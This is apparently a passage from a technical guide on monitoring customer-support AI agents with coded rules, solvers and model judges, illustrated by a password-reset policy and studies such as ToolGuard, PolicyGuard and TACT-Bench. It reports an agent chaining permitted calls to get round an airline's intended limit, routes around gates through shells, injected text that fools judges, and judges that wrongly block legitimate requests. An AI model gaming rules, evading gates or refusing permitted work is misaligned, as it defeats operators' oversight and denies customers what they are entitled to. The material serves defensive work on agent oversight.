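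Four tests aren't enough, though, because all four still pass if you delete any one of the lines about used codes, time or `valid`. Mutation testing finds such gaps by altering one condition at a time and checking that at least one test fails. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based guard for agents' tools, recommends mutation tests along with scenarios written by someone who didn't write the rules. It also warns that a rule can return the same answer every time and still be wrong.

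### ToolGuard

A long policy may need dozens of rules, so several research groups have had models write them. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe ToolGuard, the IBM system that the near-miss study later used. Most of its work takes place before deployment:

1. For each tool, a model lists the policy items that apply to it and quotes the sentences they came from. Further prompts look for missed items, split compound ones, merge duplicates and set aside any that code couldn't check before the call.
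2. The model writes example requests that comply with each item, and others that break it.
3. A person can correct the items and examples. The review screen highlights the parts of the policy that no item covers.
4. A program builds the outline of the code from the tools' specifications, with an empty function for each guard.
5. A model turns the examples into tests and then writes one function per item. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

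The airline policy in *τ-bench* allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance, and the customer must always confirm the cancellation. ToolGuard should attach all these rules to `cancel_reservation`. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the guard rejects the call if any of the tool's functions fails. These functions can read the conversation, the call's arguments and the database.

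#### How well it worked

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the stages separately. For the first, they matched policy passages to the airline's 14 tools by hand and compared the models' lists with their own. GPT-4o found 77% of the correct passages, and 88% of the passages it listed were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 57%. When the researchers added irrelevant retail policies after the airline's, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the two percentages, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Missed passages are the more serious error, because a reviewer can spot and delete a wrong passage in the list but has to reread the policy to find a missing one.

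To test the code, the researchers wrote 61 tests, 25 with permitted requests and 36 with forbidden ones. GPT-4.1's guards passed an average of 82% across the tools when the model worked from the handmade list, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's. On the worst tool they passed 54%. More of the errors were on permitted requests, often because the model had invented code that kept the guard from finishing. A gate that fails closed would refuse those requests, even though customers were allowed to make them.

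Finally, they ran an agent ten times on each of the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Its success rate rose from 45.0% without guards to 68.5% with them, and the share of tasks it solved in all ten runs rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. These tasks are a poor test of whether the guards block permitted requests, since all of them involve a forbidden one. The guards raised 217 alerts in 100 of the 220 runs, but the paper doesn't report how many were correct.

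The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may need less elaborate help. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 rules from the airline policy in a single call, and the rules gave the right answer on 32 of 33 handwritten tests. When used to check the agent's calls on *τ²-Bench*, the rules blocked 33 of them, including 14 cancellations that the policy didn't allow. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 points.

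ToolGuard began as a research project and is now also available in Langflow, a program for designing agent workflows. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that lets users write policies in plain language and has ToolGuard generate guard code from them. The component can then reuse that code instead of regenerating it. Operators should reuse the code once someone has reviewed it, since newly generated code may contain new mistakes.

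### Translating the policy into logic

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the policy into logical formulas instead of ordinary code. It checks calls with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. When the agent proposes a call, a model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call's arguments. The solver adds these facts to the policy's formulas and searches for a way the call could be permitted. If there is none, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the conflicting conditions. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

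The direction of each formula is easy to get wrong. Here are two translations of the reset sentence, where → means "if … then":

```text
too weak:   code_confirmed → may_reset
correct:    may_reset → code_confirmed
```

If nobody has confirmed a code, the weak formula places no limit on `may_reset`, because it applies only when somebody has. The solver can then make `may_reset` true, and the reset runs. The correct formula requires a confirmed code for any permitted reset, so the solver cannot make `may_reset` true and the harness blocks the call.

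Winston and colleagues found this mistake in an automatic translation of the airline policy. The translation permitted cancellation within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid it afterwards, so the solver allowed late cancellations. People who read "you can cancel within 24 hours" assume they can't cancel later, but a formula has to include that rule. The word "only" in the reset sentence makes the need for such a rule easier to notice.

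The researchers tried four ways of translating the 1,242-word policy into formulas. When they asked a model to write the formulas directly, its output contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. Returning the solver's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the result was only 50 to 60 lines long and omitted many conditions. An automated reasoning tool from AWS produced about 600 lines, which a model judged to cover about 95% of the policy, but many rules were still too weak. The researchers then gave that tool extra instructions and corrected its output by hand to produce the version they used.

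They tested this version on the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, with four runs per task and GPT-4.1 as the agent. About half of the agent's mutating calls were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. With the solver, the agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate improved only slightly. But it was more consistent. Its chance of solving a task four times in a row was 26% lower than its chance of solving it once, compared with 40% lower without the solver.

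Two features of the study weaken these results. The researchers found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark and repairing what failed, so they tested the rules partly on tasks that had shaped them. The solver also relied on GPT-4o for its facts. The solver's reasoning is exact, but if GPT-4o reads the wrong booking date, the verdict will be wrong, and the same call may get a different verdict next time.

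### Comparing the rules with the policy

Some omissions follow a pattern that a program can catch. A model that translates "users may view their own records" into a rule may leave out the condition that the records belong to the user. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) searches the original sentence for such qualifiers and returns the rule to the model if the rule has no matching condition. In the reset sentence, the qualifier is "on file", and a rule without it would accept the codes that the Instagram attackers sent to their own mailboxes.

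*MANTRA* (2026) compares two formal translations of the same manual. One describes when each tool is available and what it changes, and the other lists rules for the tool calls, such as requiring a stock check before anyone assigns a warehouse worker to an order. A solver searches for a series of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two translations disagree, and a person can compare any it finds with the manual. However, the solver can't detect a misreading that both translations share.

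An operator also can't measure a gate's errors with the gate's own rules. The gate blocks every call that breaks them, so the count of violations is always zero. *NOMOS* (2026), another system that turns written policies into gates, therefore scores its agents with separate handwritten rules, 16 for an airline and 11 for a shop. Its researchers added two of the shop's rules only after an audit, so reference rules can have gaps too. They resolved disputed verdicts about facts such as a booking time or an order's status by working out those facts again from the recorded tool results.

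Some rules are deliberately stricter than the policy because code can't test the policy's exact condition. Sankar and colleagues had two such rules among 45 and kept a separate count of the calls those two stopped. Without a separate count, agents that followed the policy will appear to have broken it.

### How often generated checkers are wrong

The largest test of checkers written by models found that the checkers reject too many solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks from six benchmarks. For each task, the model had to write a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions the models hadn't seen, including unusual but correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

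Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall in the harness that all 19 models shared, with 67.4% of correct solutions accepted and 94.6% of incorrect ones rejected. Tasks that depend on a database or a series of interactions, which are the most like customer support, were the hardest. On these, the checkers accepted an average of 27.7% of correct solutions.

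These programs judged whether an agent had completed a whole task, and nobody reviewed them, so the figures aren't estimates of the error rate of a reviewed rule about password resets. They do show that a checker can be good at catching mistakes and still be useless. On the database and interaction tasks, the checkers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

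#### The banking cases

Yin and colleagues read some of GPT-6 Astra's faulty checkers to find out why they failed. Five were for banking tasks from *τ²-Bench*, where the customer as well as the agent can call tools, and each rejected all nine correct solutions to its task. Three accepted calls only from the agent, or had no branch for the customer's calls, although the agent had properly authorised the customer to make them. The other two had a list of permitted tools that left out a lookup of the customer's past disputes, so they treated it as a forbidden change, although it only reads data and the task allowed it.

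A reset checker that reads only the agent's calls would wrongly flag resets for customers who entered their codes on the company's website. If the checker also requires an exact series of calls, it would flag an agent that looks up an account twice.

The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is. In the records of nine models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Testing each of these checkers on one complete, correct solution would have revealed the problem. The models that wrote the five banking checkers had tried such a test, but none of their correct examples passed, and they submitted the checkers anyway.

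Other faulty checkers had passed tests written by the same people, who made the same assumptions in both. One checker treated an omitted optional argument as blank instead of using the default value in the tool's description, and its tests missed the error because every correct example included the argument. An operator should therefore test a rule on at least one complete authorised conversation and then on versions of it that differ in ways the policy allows.

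People make such mistakes too. Before the experiment, the researchers audited the benchmarks' checkers and removed 45 of 267 tasks because their checkers were faulty. In 35 of those tasks, the checker counted tests that hadn't run as passes.

#### The price of strict rules

Rules that reject too much can make an agent almost useless. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared five sets of rules in 225 controlled runs with deliberate faults and misuse. Moving from the loosest set to the strictest raised the share of violations prevented from zero to 68.1%, but cut the share of tasks completed from 35.6% to 6.7%. An operator who looked only at violations would choose the strictest set and miss the fall in completed tasks.

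### Precision and recall

As in the near-miss study, precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the checker flags. Precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is the share of authorised calls that the checker flags.

Say a company carries out 10,000 resets in a month and 1% of them are violations. Its checker has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

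| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Authorised resets | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The checker raises 293 flags, of which 95 are right, so its precision is 32%. Two flags out of three are false alarms, even though the checker correctly passes 98% of authorised resets, because there are 99 authorised resets for every violation.

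The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 293 | 32% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 298 | 34% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 105 | 91% |
| Violations fall to 0.1% of resets | 209 | 5% |

When violations are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. Precision also falls when the agent improves, even if the checker stays the same, so a precision measured on last year's agent may no longer hold.

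Precision also has to be compared with the share of all cases that are violations. In *PROBE* (2026), people and a model judge reviewed the same 207 cases, about 20% of which were violations. The judge had 90% recall and 24% precision, so a case it flagged was only slightly more likely to be a violation than one picked at random.

A coded rule's false alarms usually share a cause, so they are easier to fix than a model's. If most of the 198 false alarms came from customers who properly used their old password, adding one branch to the rule would remove those. The baggage gate described earlier, which was wrong in 40 of 42 rejections, needed that kind of fix.

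Reporting every flag as a violation would nearly triple the apparent rate, from 1% to 2.93%. If the operator knows the checker's error rates, the true rate follows from the share of resets flagged:

```text
true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)
          = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02)
          = 0.01
```

This estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when violations are rare. If the false-positive rate were 2.5%, the same 293 flags would imply a true violation rate of less than 0.5%.

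### Sampling the resets that no rule flagged

The operator could measure the checker's precision by reading all 293 flags, but not its recall, because the five missed violations are among the 9,707 resets that nobody read. To estimate recall, someone also has to read a random sample of those resets.

The sample has to be large. If a reviewer reads 300 of the unflagged resets, there is an 85% chance that none of the five is among them. If the reviewer finds no violations, the upper limit at 95% confidence is still about 95 missed violations in the whole group, so the checker's recall could be as low as 50%. To bring that limit down to 10, the reviewer would have to read about 2,500 resets and find no violations.

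An operator can use a reviewer's time better by sampling some groups more heavily, such as resets shortly after a change of address or just before a complaint. The operator then has to weight each group by its size when estimating the overall rate. The operator can also plant known violations on test accounts and count how many the checker flags, although this measures recall only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

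#### What the text patterns missed

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows what can happen when a reviewer reads only the flagged cases. The study tested whether a file of written rules restrains coding agents. After each run, the harness searched the agent's final message for phrases suggesting, for example, that the agent had asked a person before a destructive action or had noticed a planted instruction. Dhuri at first read only the messages that matched.

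A broader search of all 687 messages then found 70 candidates that the harness hadn't flagged, and Dhuri confirmed 68 of them. They included 22 requests for confirmation, which the original pattern had missed because it didn't include the phrase "decision needed from a person". The corrected counts showed that the harness had found only 7 of 28 requests for confirmation and 16 of 27 messages that pointed out a planted instruction.

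The figure of 68 out of 70 measures the precision of the broader search, not the rate at which the patterns missed things, because all 70 messages were selected by that search. Nine of them mentioned a login token the agent had found, for which the harness had no pattern. Nobody read the messages that matched neither search, including those from 18 of the 45 runs with a planted instruction, so the harness may have missed still more. Dhuri did all the reading alone, and did this part after opening the key that linked messages to agents.

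The patterns searched what agents wrote, not their tool calls, so the result doesn't apply directly to a rule that checks arguments. But it is a warning for operators who search transcripts for approvals. If Mara's company searched chats for "I confirm", it would miss every customer who typed "yes, go ahead" instead.

The study's code checkers had the opposite problem. All 31 possible bugs they flagged in the agents' code were false alarms. The runs without the rules file had 11 flags and those with it had 6, so without reading the flags, Dhuri might have concluded that the file nearly halved the number of bugs.

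### What a clean result shows

The limit of three divided by the number of runs, used earlier for invented codes, applies to any test that finds no violations. It comes from the chance of a clean result, which for 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ if the agent's true violation rate is p. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

```text
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
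p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a company with 10,000 resets a month, that would be 100 unauthorised resets a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an unauthorised reset. Dhuri found no forbidden actions in several groups of 15 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate in each group could still have been as high as about 20%.

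The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are six repeats of 50 scenarios, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, they provide little more information than 50 runs would, and the limit is closer to 6%. The calculation also assumes that the checker misses nothing. If the checker's recall is 50%, the limit for 300 independent runs doubles from about 1% to about 2%.

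The runs must also give the agent a chance to break the rule. If only 60 of the 300 simulated customers lacked a valid code, only those 60 runs test for resets without one, and the limit is about 5%. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two guards and found no violations with either, but it also found none without a guard, so the result is no evidence that the guards work. Some of Dhuri's zeros have a similar flaw, because a mistake in a script caused a gate to block the forbidden requests in many of the runs. Those runs would have ended without a violation whatever the agent tried.

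## What fixed rules cannot decide

A fixed rule can decide only what code can work out from the record, even if the rule passes every test. Some conditions on a reset can't be enforced by any program that watches an agent and blocks its calls. Many others are enforceable in principle but depend on evidence that code can't interpret, such as a customer's reply.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the policies that a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it when necessary. According to the summary in Basin et al. (2012), such a policy must describe a safety property. The sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and a compliant run must comply at every step. Any breach therefore happens at a definite step, and the monitoring program can stop the run just before it.

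The policy "never reset an account's password unless `check_code` has accepted a code for it since the last reset" fits, because the reset is the definite step. Schneider specified such policies with automata, which have a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. For one account, the automaton is:

```text
unverified  -- code accepted -->  verified
verified    -- reset ---------->  unverified
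```

A reset isn't a permitted move from the unverified state, so the monitor blocks it. The program that kept a table of verified accounts runs one of these automata for each account in each conversation.

A gate that can only block tool calls can't enforce the policy "notify the owner after every reset". If nobody has sent Mara a notice by noon, someone may still send it at one o'clock, so no record of events so far can prove a breach. Stopping the agent wouldn't help, because a stopped agent sends no notices. A one-hour deadline would make a breach detectable at a definite time, but the gate still couldn't prevent it, because the deadline passes whichever calls are blocked. Enforcing the policy requires a monitor that can add actions as well as block them. For example, the harness can send the notice itself whenever `reset_password` returns success.

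Some policies can't be checked from a single conversation. For example, a policy might require that a thief can't learn from the agent's rejections whether an address is on file. To check this, an operator has to run the same conversation twice, once with an address that is on file and once with one that isn't, and compare the replies.

### Conditions that depend on meaning

If Mara's company also required the customer's consent to the reset, a reset without consent would break that requirement at a definite step, so Schneider's result wouldn't rule out enforcing it. The difficulty is recognising consent. If the agent asks whether to reset the password for Mara's home account, "go on then" is consent, but "yes, though I meant my work account" isn't.

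*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* into 43 requirements and finds that code can check only 14 of them from a call's arguments. The other 29 depend on earlier events. By the paper's labels, 10 of these need only the result of an earlier lookup, so a rule that can read the tool-call list could check them too. The remaining 19 requirements, or 44% of the total, depend at least partly on what the customer or the agent said.

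A cleverer rule can't make up for missing evidence. Let p be the probability that a call complies, given the call and everything that came before it. If a checker sees only the call and estimates this probability, the lowest average squared error it can reach is:

```text
E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | call) ]
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains with the full history. The second is the error added by not having the history. Suppose nine out of ten identical reset calls follow clear consent and the tenth follows a clear refusal. A checker given only the call does best by assigning a 0.9 probability of authorisation every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. A checker that correctly interprets the conversation as well could have an error of zero.

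The simplest remedy is to record consent in a form that code can check. The chat window can show a button labelled with the account and the delivery address, and the harness can log the click with both values. A gate then allows the reset only if the call's arguments match the logged values, so Mara has to click again if she changes the account. A button doesn't work over the phone, and a click proves only that the person in the chat consented, not that she owns the account. A model has to read the conversation where a button isn't practical.

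### Requirements nobody wrote down

Suppose Mara mentions that her former partner still reads her email. The agent sends a code to that address, she returns it, and all five conditions hold. Most human support workers would ask for another address, but the policy doesn't require that, so no rule written from the policy will either.

Under the definition used here, this reset isn't a violation. The operator still needs to find gaps like this in the policy. Complaints are a good place to look, as are cases that staff handled differently from the agent. The person responsible for the policy can then add a condition, such as requiring a different contact whenever the customer reports that someone else can read messages sent to the first one.

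A model that turns a policy into rules may fill a gap in the policy without flagging the addition. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the airline policy into checklists, then compared all 48 items with the original text. Two had no basis in it. One required the agent to check that a reservation belonged to the customer, which most airlines would presumably want. But the operator should decide openly whether to add that rule, because otherwise the checker will penalise agents for breaking a rule that isn't in their instructions.

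### Tools that can do almost anything

A support agent might also have a shell, which runs any command, or a browser. It could then change Mara's password without calling `reset_password`, by running a database command or filling in a form on the staff console. A rule that searches commands for the word "password" can miss a script that assembles the word from pieces, or one that the agent saved in an earlier call. Because of the halting problem, no checker can work out in advance what every possible script will do.

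As with other routes around a gate, the remedy is to give the shell and the browser credentials that can't change passwords. Most support agents need neither tool.

### Disclosures in the agent's messages

A thief may ask which address the company has on file for Mara. If the agent has already looked up the account, it can answer without another tool call, so a gate on calls has nothing to block. Kang and colleagues, whose judge checks only mutating calls, point out that an agent could also promise a refund without triggering a check.

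The most reliable protection is to keep the information from the model until it's needed. `find_account` could return a masked address, and a separate function could return the full one after `check_code` has accepted a code. The harness can also search each reply for the account's stored details before sending it. That search catches an exact copy of the address, but the harness would need a model to recognise that a reply such as "it's the one from your old university" is also a disclosure.

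### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through calls that the policy permits individually. In November 2025, Anthropic described a case from the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, in which a customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The policy forbids this, but it lets customers change the cabin of a booking if they haven't yet flown any part of it. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored the run as a failure because the agent was supposed to refuse. Anthropic called the solution legitimate but acknowledged that finding a way around intended limits could count as gaming the rules in other contexts.

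Upgrading the booking and then changing the flights was arguably legitimate, because each call met its conditions when the agent made it. After the upgrade the booking was no longer basic economy, and the customer had paid the difference in price. But the airline may have meant to stop people who buy its cheapest tickets from changing their flights, and the two steps defeat that purpose. The policy also refunds the difference when a customer moves to a cheaper cabin. Read literally, it would let a customer upgrade, change flights and then downgrade, so the upgrade would cost nothing.

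By the definition used here, the agent committed no violation, because both calls met their conditions. The airline must decide whether to close this gap in its rules. If it does, code can easily enforce a rule against changing flights on any booking that was basic economy when the conversation began. This rule is a safety property because checking it requires only the booking's history.

A thief who changes the address on an account and then asks for a reset is using the same kind of gap. A rule that checks only the current conversation doesn't stop someone who takes the first step today and the second tomorrow. That may be acceptable for an airline, since the customer has held a more expensive ticket overnight, but it isn't acceptable for a reset.

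In each of these cases, code can enforce the rule once somebody has noticed the combination, but finding combinations in advance is harder. An operator can list the calls that change a fact that another call's conditions depend on, such as an address, a cabin or an order's status, and test each pair.

### How a model judge reads the dialogue

For conditions that remain a matter of meaning, an operator can use a model judge. Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, works as a gate:

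1. The agent proposes a mutating call, and the harness holds it.
2. The harness gives a second model the call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation, including earlier tool results.
3. The judge marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to trust facts only if a tool has confirmed them, whatever the customer claims.
4. The judge passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing.
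5. The agent receives that message as an error and can put the problem right.

For a reset, the judge might mark the code requirement as met because `check_code` returned `valid: true`, and the consent requirement as not met because Mara had named a different account. The agent would then ask her which account she meant.

This method depends on the judge seeing the messages between customer and agent. Without a checklist, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26% of runs on the airline tasks that required a change. When the researchers also removed those messages from the judge's input, it succeeded in none of 104 runs.

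#### Results and cost

Kang and colleagues ran each of 50 airline tasks four times and counted the tasks that an agent solved all four times. The judge was always the same model as the agent. All three models now have successors.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard's coded rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

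Most of the improvement came from refusals. With the judge, each of the three agents solved all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. An independent judge also helped more than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it solved 50% of the tasks every time.

The judge added 0.7 to 1.6 cents to the cost of a conversation, depending on the model. It also made conversations longer, by an average of 13 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini, which matters more to a customer than the added cost. Replacing the GPT-5.4 judge with a smaller version cut the typical check from 7.9 seconds to 2.6, but the share of tasks solved every time fell from 58% to 52%.

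#### How the judge went wrong

The judge wrongly passed one call after accepting the agent's false claim that a gift card covered a fare difference. It wrongly passed another after accepting that a flight existed on the requested date, when it didn't. The tools rejected both calls, but a reset tool that accepts anything wouldn't have rejected a call based on a similar mistake.

The judge also blocked calls it should have passed. One customer confirmed the changes and the payment and told the agent to go ahead, but the judge rejected this because the reply wasn't literally "yes". Operators adopt a model judge largely to avoid this kind of mistake. In another task, the judge required a formal offer of insurance even though the customer had already declined it. The checklist contributed to such errors by turning details the policy only mentions into required steps.

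False claims and planted text weakened the judge somewhat. The share of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 handled correctly in all four runs fell from 100% to between 88% and 96%, depending on the attack. The instruction to trust tool results is a weakness because an attacker may be able to put text into a field that a tool returns.

### Rules and a judge on the same attacks

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coded rules and a model judge against simulated customers who tried to get things a shop's policy forbids. The customers couldn't see the policy, but they adapted to the agent's replies. Each forbidden request had at least one legitimate counterpart, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everyone.

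The benchmark's password-reset tool allows calls that the policy forbids. `send_password_reset_link` takes a user and an email address, checks that the user exists and reports that it has sent the link. The tool's description says to use only a verified address on the account, but no code checks this. Sending a link doesn't change the benchmark's database, so a forbidden call can be detected only from the list of tool calls.

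The researchers wrote the coded rules by hand from the policy. The rules read a call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results, but not the dialogue. The judge was adapted from PolicyGuard. The table gives averages across six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | No defence | Coded rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
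| Forbidden call | 16.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Other unauthorised change | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Permitted alternative not completed | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Combined score | 54.7 | 63.3 | 56.8 |

The total failure rate understates how well both defences prevented violations. Without a defence, more than half of the failures involved no unauthorised act. In those runs, the agent resisted the forbidden request but didn't complete a permitted alternative, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. The rate of failures involving forbidden calls or unauthorised changes fell from 17.3% to 8.4% with the rules and 6.6% with the judge. Neither defence helped agents complete the permitted alternative.

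The models failed the password-reset scenario in 75.9% of runs on average, but that isn't the rate at which they sent links to thieves. Sending a link to an address on file also counts as a failure if the customer has said she can't read that inbox, because the policy then requires a secure recovery request. The coded rules allow that link because every argument in the tool call is correct and only the dialogue shows that the customer can't read the inbox. Their one other known limitation is that they can't distinguish a customer asking for a refund that the shop has approved from one using the same approval to keep an item she should return.

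#### Why the rules had the better combined score

The combined score gives an agent credit for refusing a forbidden request in proportion to its success on the legitimate counterparts. An agent that refuses the forbidden request but completes only one of two counterparts scores 0.5, and one that doesn't refuse scores zero. The rules raised the average by 8.6 points, and the judge raised it by 2.0.

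The judge lost points by blocking calls in legitimate conversations. It stopped at least one call in 24.7% of them, compared with 2.6% for the rules. Many of its interventions were reasonable, such as holding a call until the customer had confirmed it. But in 8.1% of legitimate conversations it blocked an authorised call and never allowed it, and nearly all of those conversations failed. In one, the shop had already approved a refund and the customer had confirmed it, but the judge blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that the shop had completed its review.

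The rules blocked no authorised call, but the researchers had replayed the benchmark's correct actions through them before the test. An operator's new rules won't have that advantage. In Kang and colleagues' tests, coded rules from ToolGuard blocked many valid changes, and the judge did better. How carefully somebody has checked the rules may matter as much as the choice between rules and a judge.

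The results are also less precise than one would expect from the number of runs, because the attacks came from only 17 scenarios. The 95% interval for the fall in failures runs from 0.8 to 18.1 points with the rules and from 2.9 to 17.8 with the judge, so the one-point difference between them is weak evidence that one works better than the other. The judge's effect on the combined score could be anywhere from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 7.9.

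### Letting a model track the procedure

A judge that reads only mutating calls can arrive too late. In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which phone setting to change and then check the result. It may get the order wrong without making any mutating call. Kang, Yu and Hwang also built *PolicyGuide*, which follows the whole procedure:

1. Before deployment, a model converts the policy into a graph. Each node is a step with a condition for completing it, and the links give the permitted order.
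2. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model resumes from the last recorded step. It moves forward through every step whose condition the conversation or a tool result satisfies.
3. It stops at the first unmet step and tells the agent what to do next.
4. Ordinary code stores the position and the list of mutating tools that are now available. It discards any step or tool that isn't in the graph or the tool list.

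`reset_password` would stay locked until the agent had found the account, sent a code and checked it. The model decides when each step is complete and code records each decision, so the agent can't lose track of which steps are complete in a long conversation.

The lock is weaker in the tested version. The harness removes the first unauthorised mutating call after each customer message and has the second model advise the agent again. It then stops checking until the next customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. The system also lets the agent continue if the second model fails. An operator should keep the lock in force until the condition is met, and should block resets if the second model fails.

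The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four runs.

| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Only the telecom improvement over PolicyGuard is clearly more than chance. The researchers found that 27 of the 50 telecom requirements depend on completing steps in order, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop, which may explain this. A password reset has a few ordered steps that code can check, so this method helps less there than in a long troubleshooting procedure.

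The graph helped the agent only when the separate model tracked its progress. Of 40 retail tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 57.5% every time without the graph, 35.0% with the graph in its prompt, and 72.5% with the separate model's tracking.

PolicyGuide cost about 40 cents per airline conversation, whereas PolicyGuard added about one cent. PolicyGuide also made conversations more than five times as long. It handled 22 of the airline's 24 refusal tasks correctly in every run, while PolicyGuard handled all 24. In 10 of the 18 failed runs examined, the second model sent the customer to a person too early, and in the other 8 the agent omitted a required handover.

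### Dividing the work

For a reset, code should decide every condition that depends on exact values, times or call order. A model judge should read what the customer wrote, and a person should handle cases where the normal evidence is unavailable or the policy gives no answer.

| Condition | Who decides | Evidence | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role may use the tool | Code | The operator's table of roles | Block the call and alert the operator |
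| The call contains a code | Code | The call's arguments | Ask the customer for the code |
| The company issued the code for this account | Code | The issuing record | Block the call and offer a new code |
| The code and the password go to a contact on file | Code | The contact history | Offer another contact on file, or a person if the customer can't use any |
| The code passed its check first and was unexpired and unused | Code | The issuing record and the tool-call list | Send a new code |
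| The customer consented to this reset | Code if there is a button, otherwise a model judge | The logged click, or the dialogue | Ask again, naming the account and the address |

The rules should run first, and the judge should see only the calls that pass them. This saves time and money, and it prevents the judge from approving a call that the rules have blocked. Otherwise, a thief could get a blocked reset approved just by persuading the judge.

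The judge can also look for facts that make a reset wrong even when it follows the rules, such as Mara's remark about her former partner or a customer's statement that she can't read the inbox. The operator should put these cases in the policy, so that the judge applies a written condition rather than its own idea of caution.

A judge's rejection shouldn't be final for the customer. If a judge wrongly blocked resets as often as the one in *TACT-Bench* permanently blocked legitimate requests, a company with 9,900 authorised resets a month would turn away about 800 people. When the only doubt is about consent, the agent can ask the customer one direct question and retry the call. If the judge still rejects it, the case should go to a person.

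That person needs to see the original records because the agent's summary may repeat a false claim. If they approve the reset, the system should log a single-use approval for that account and that address, which the gate can check like any other evidence. The person should also read a sample of the judge's decisions, including the calls it passed. If the judge keeps making the same mistake about consent, the operator may be able to replace that part of its work with a button or a rule.
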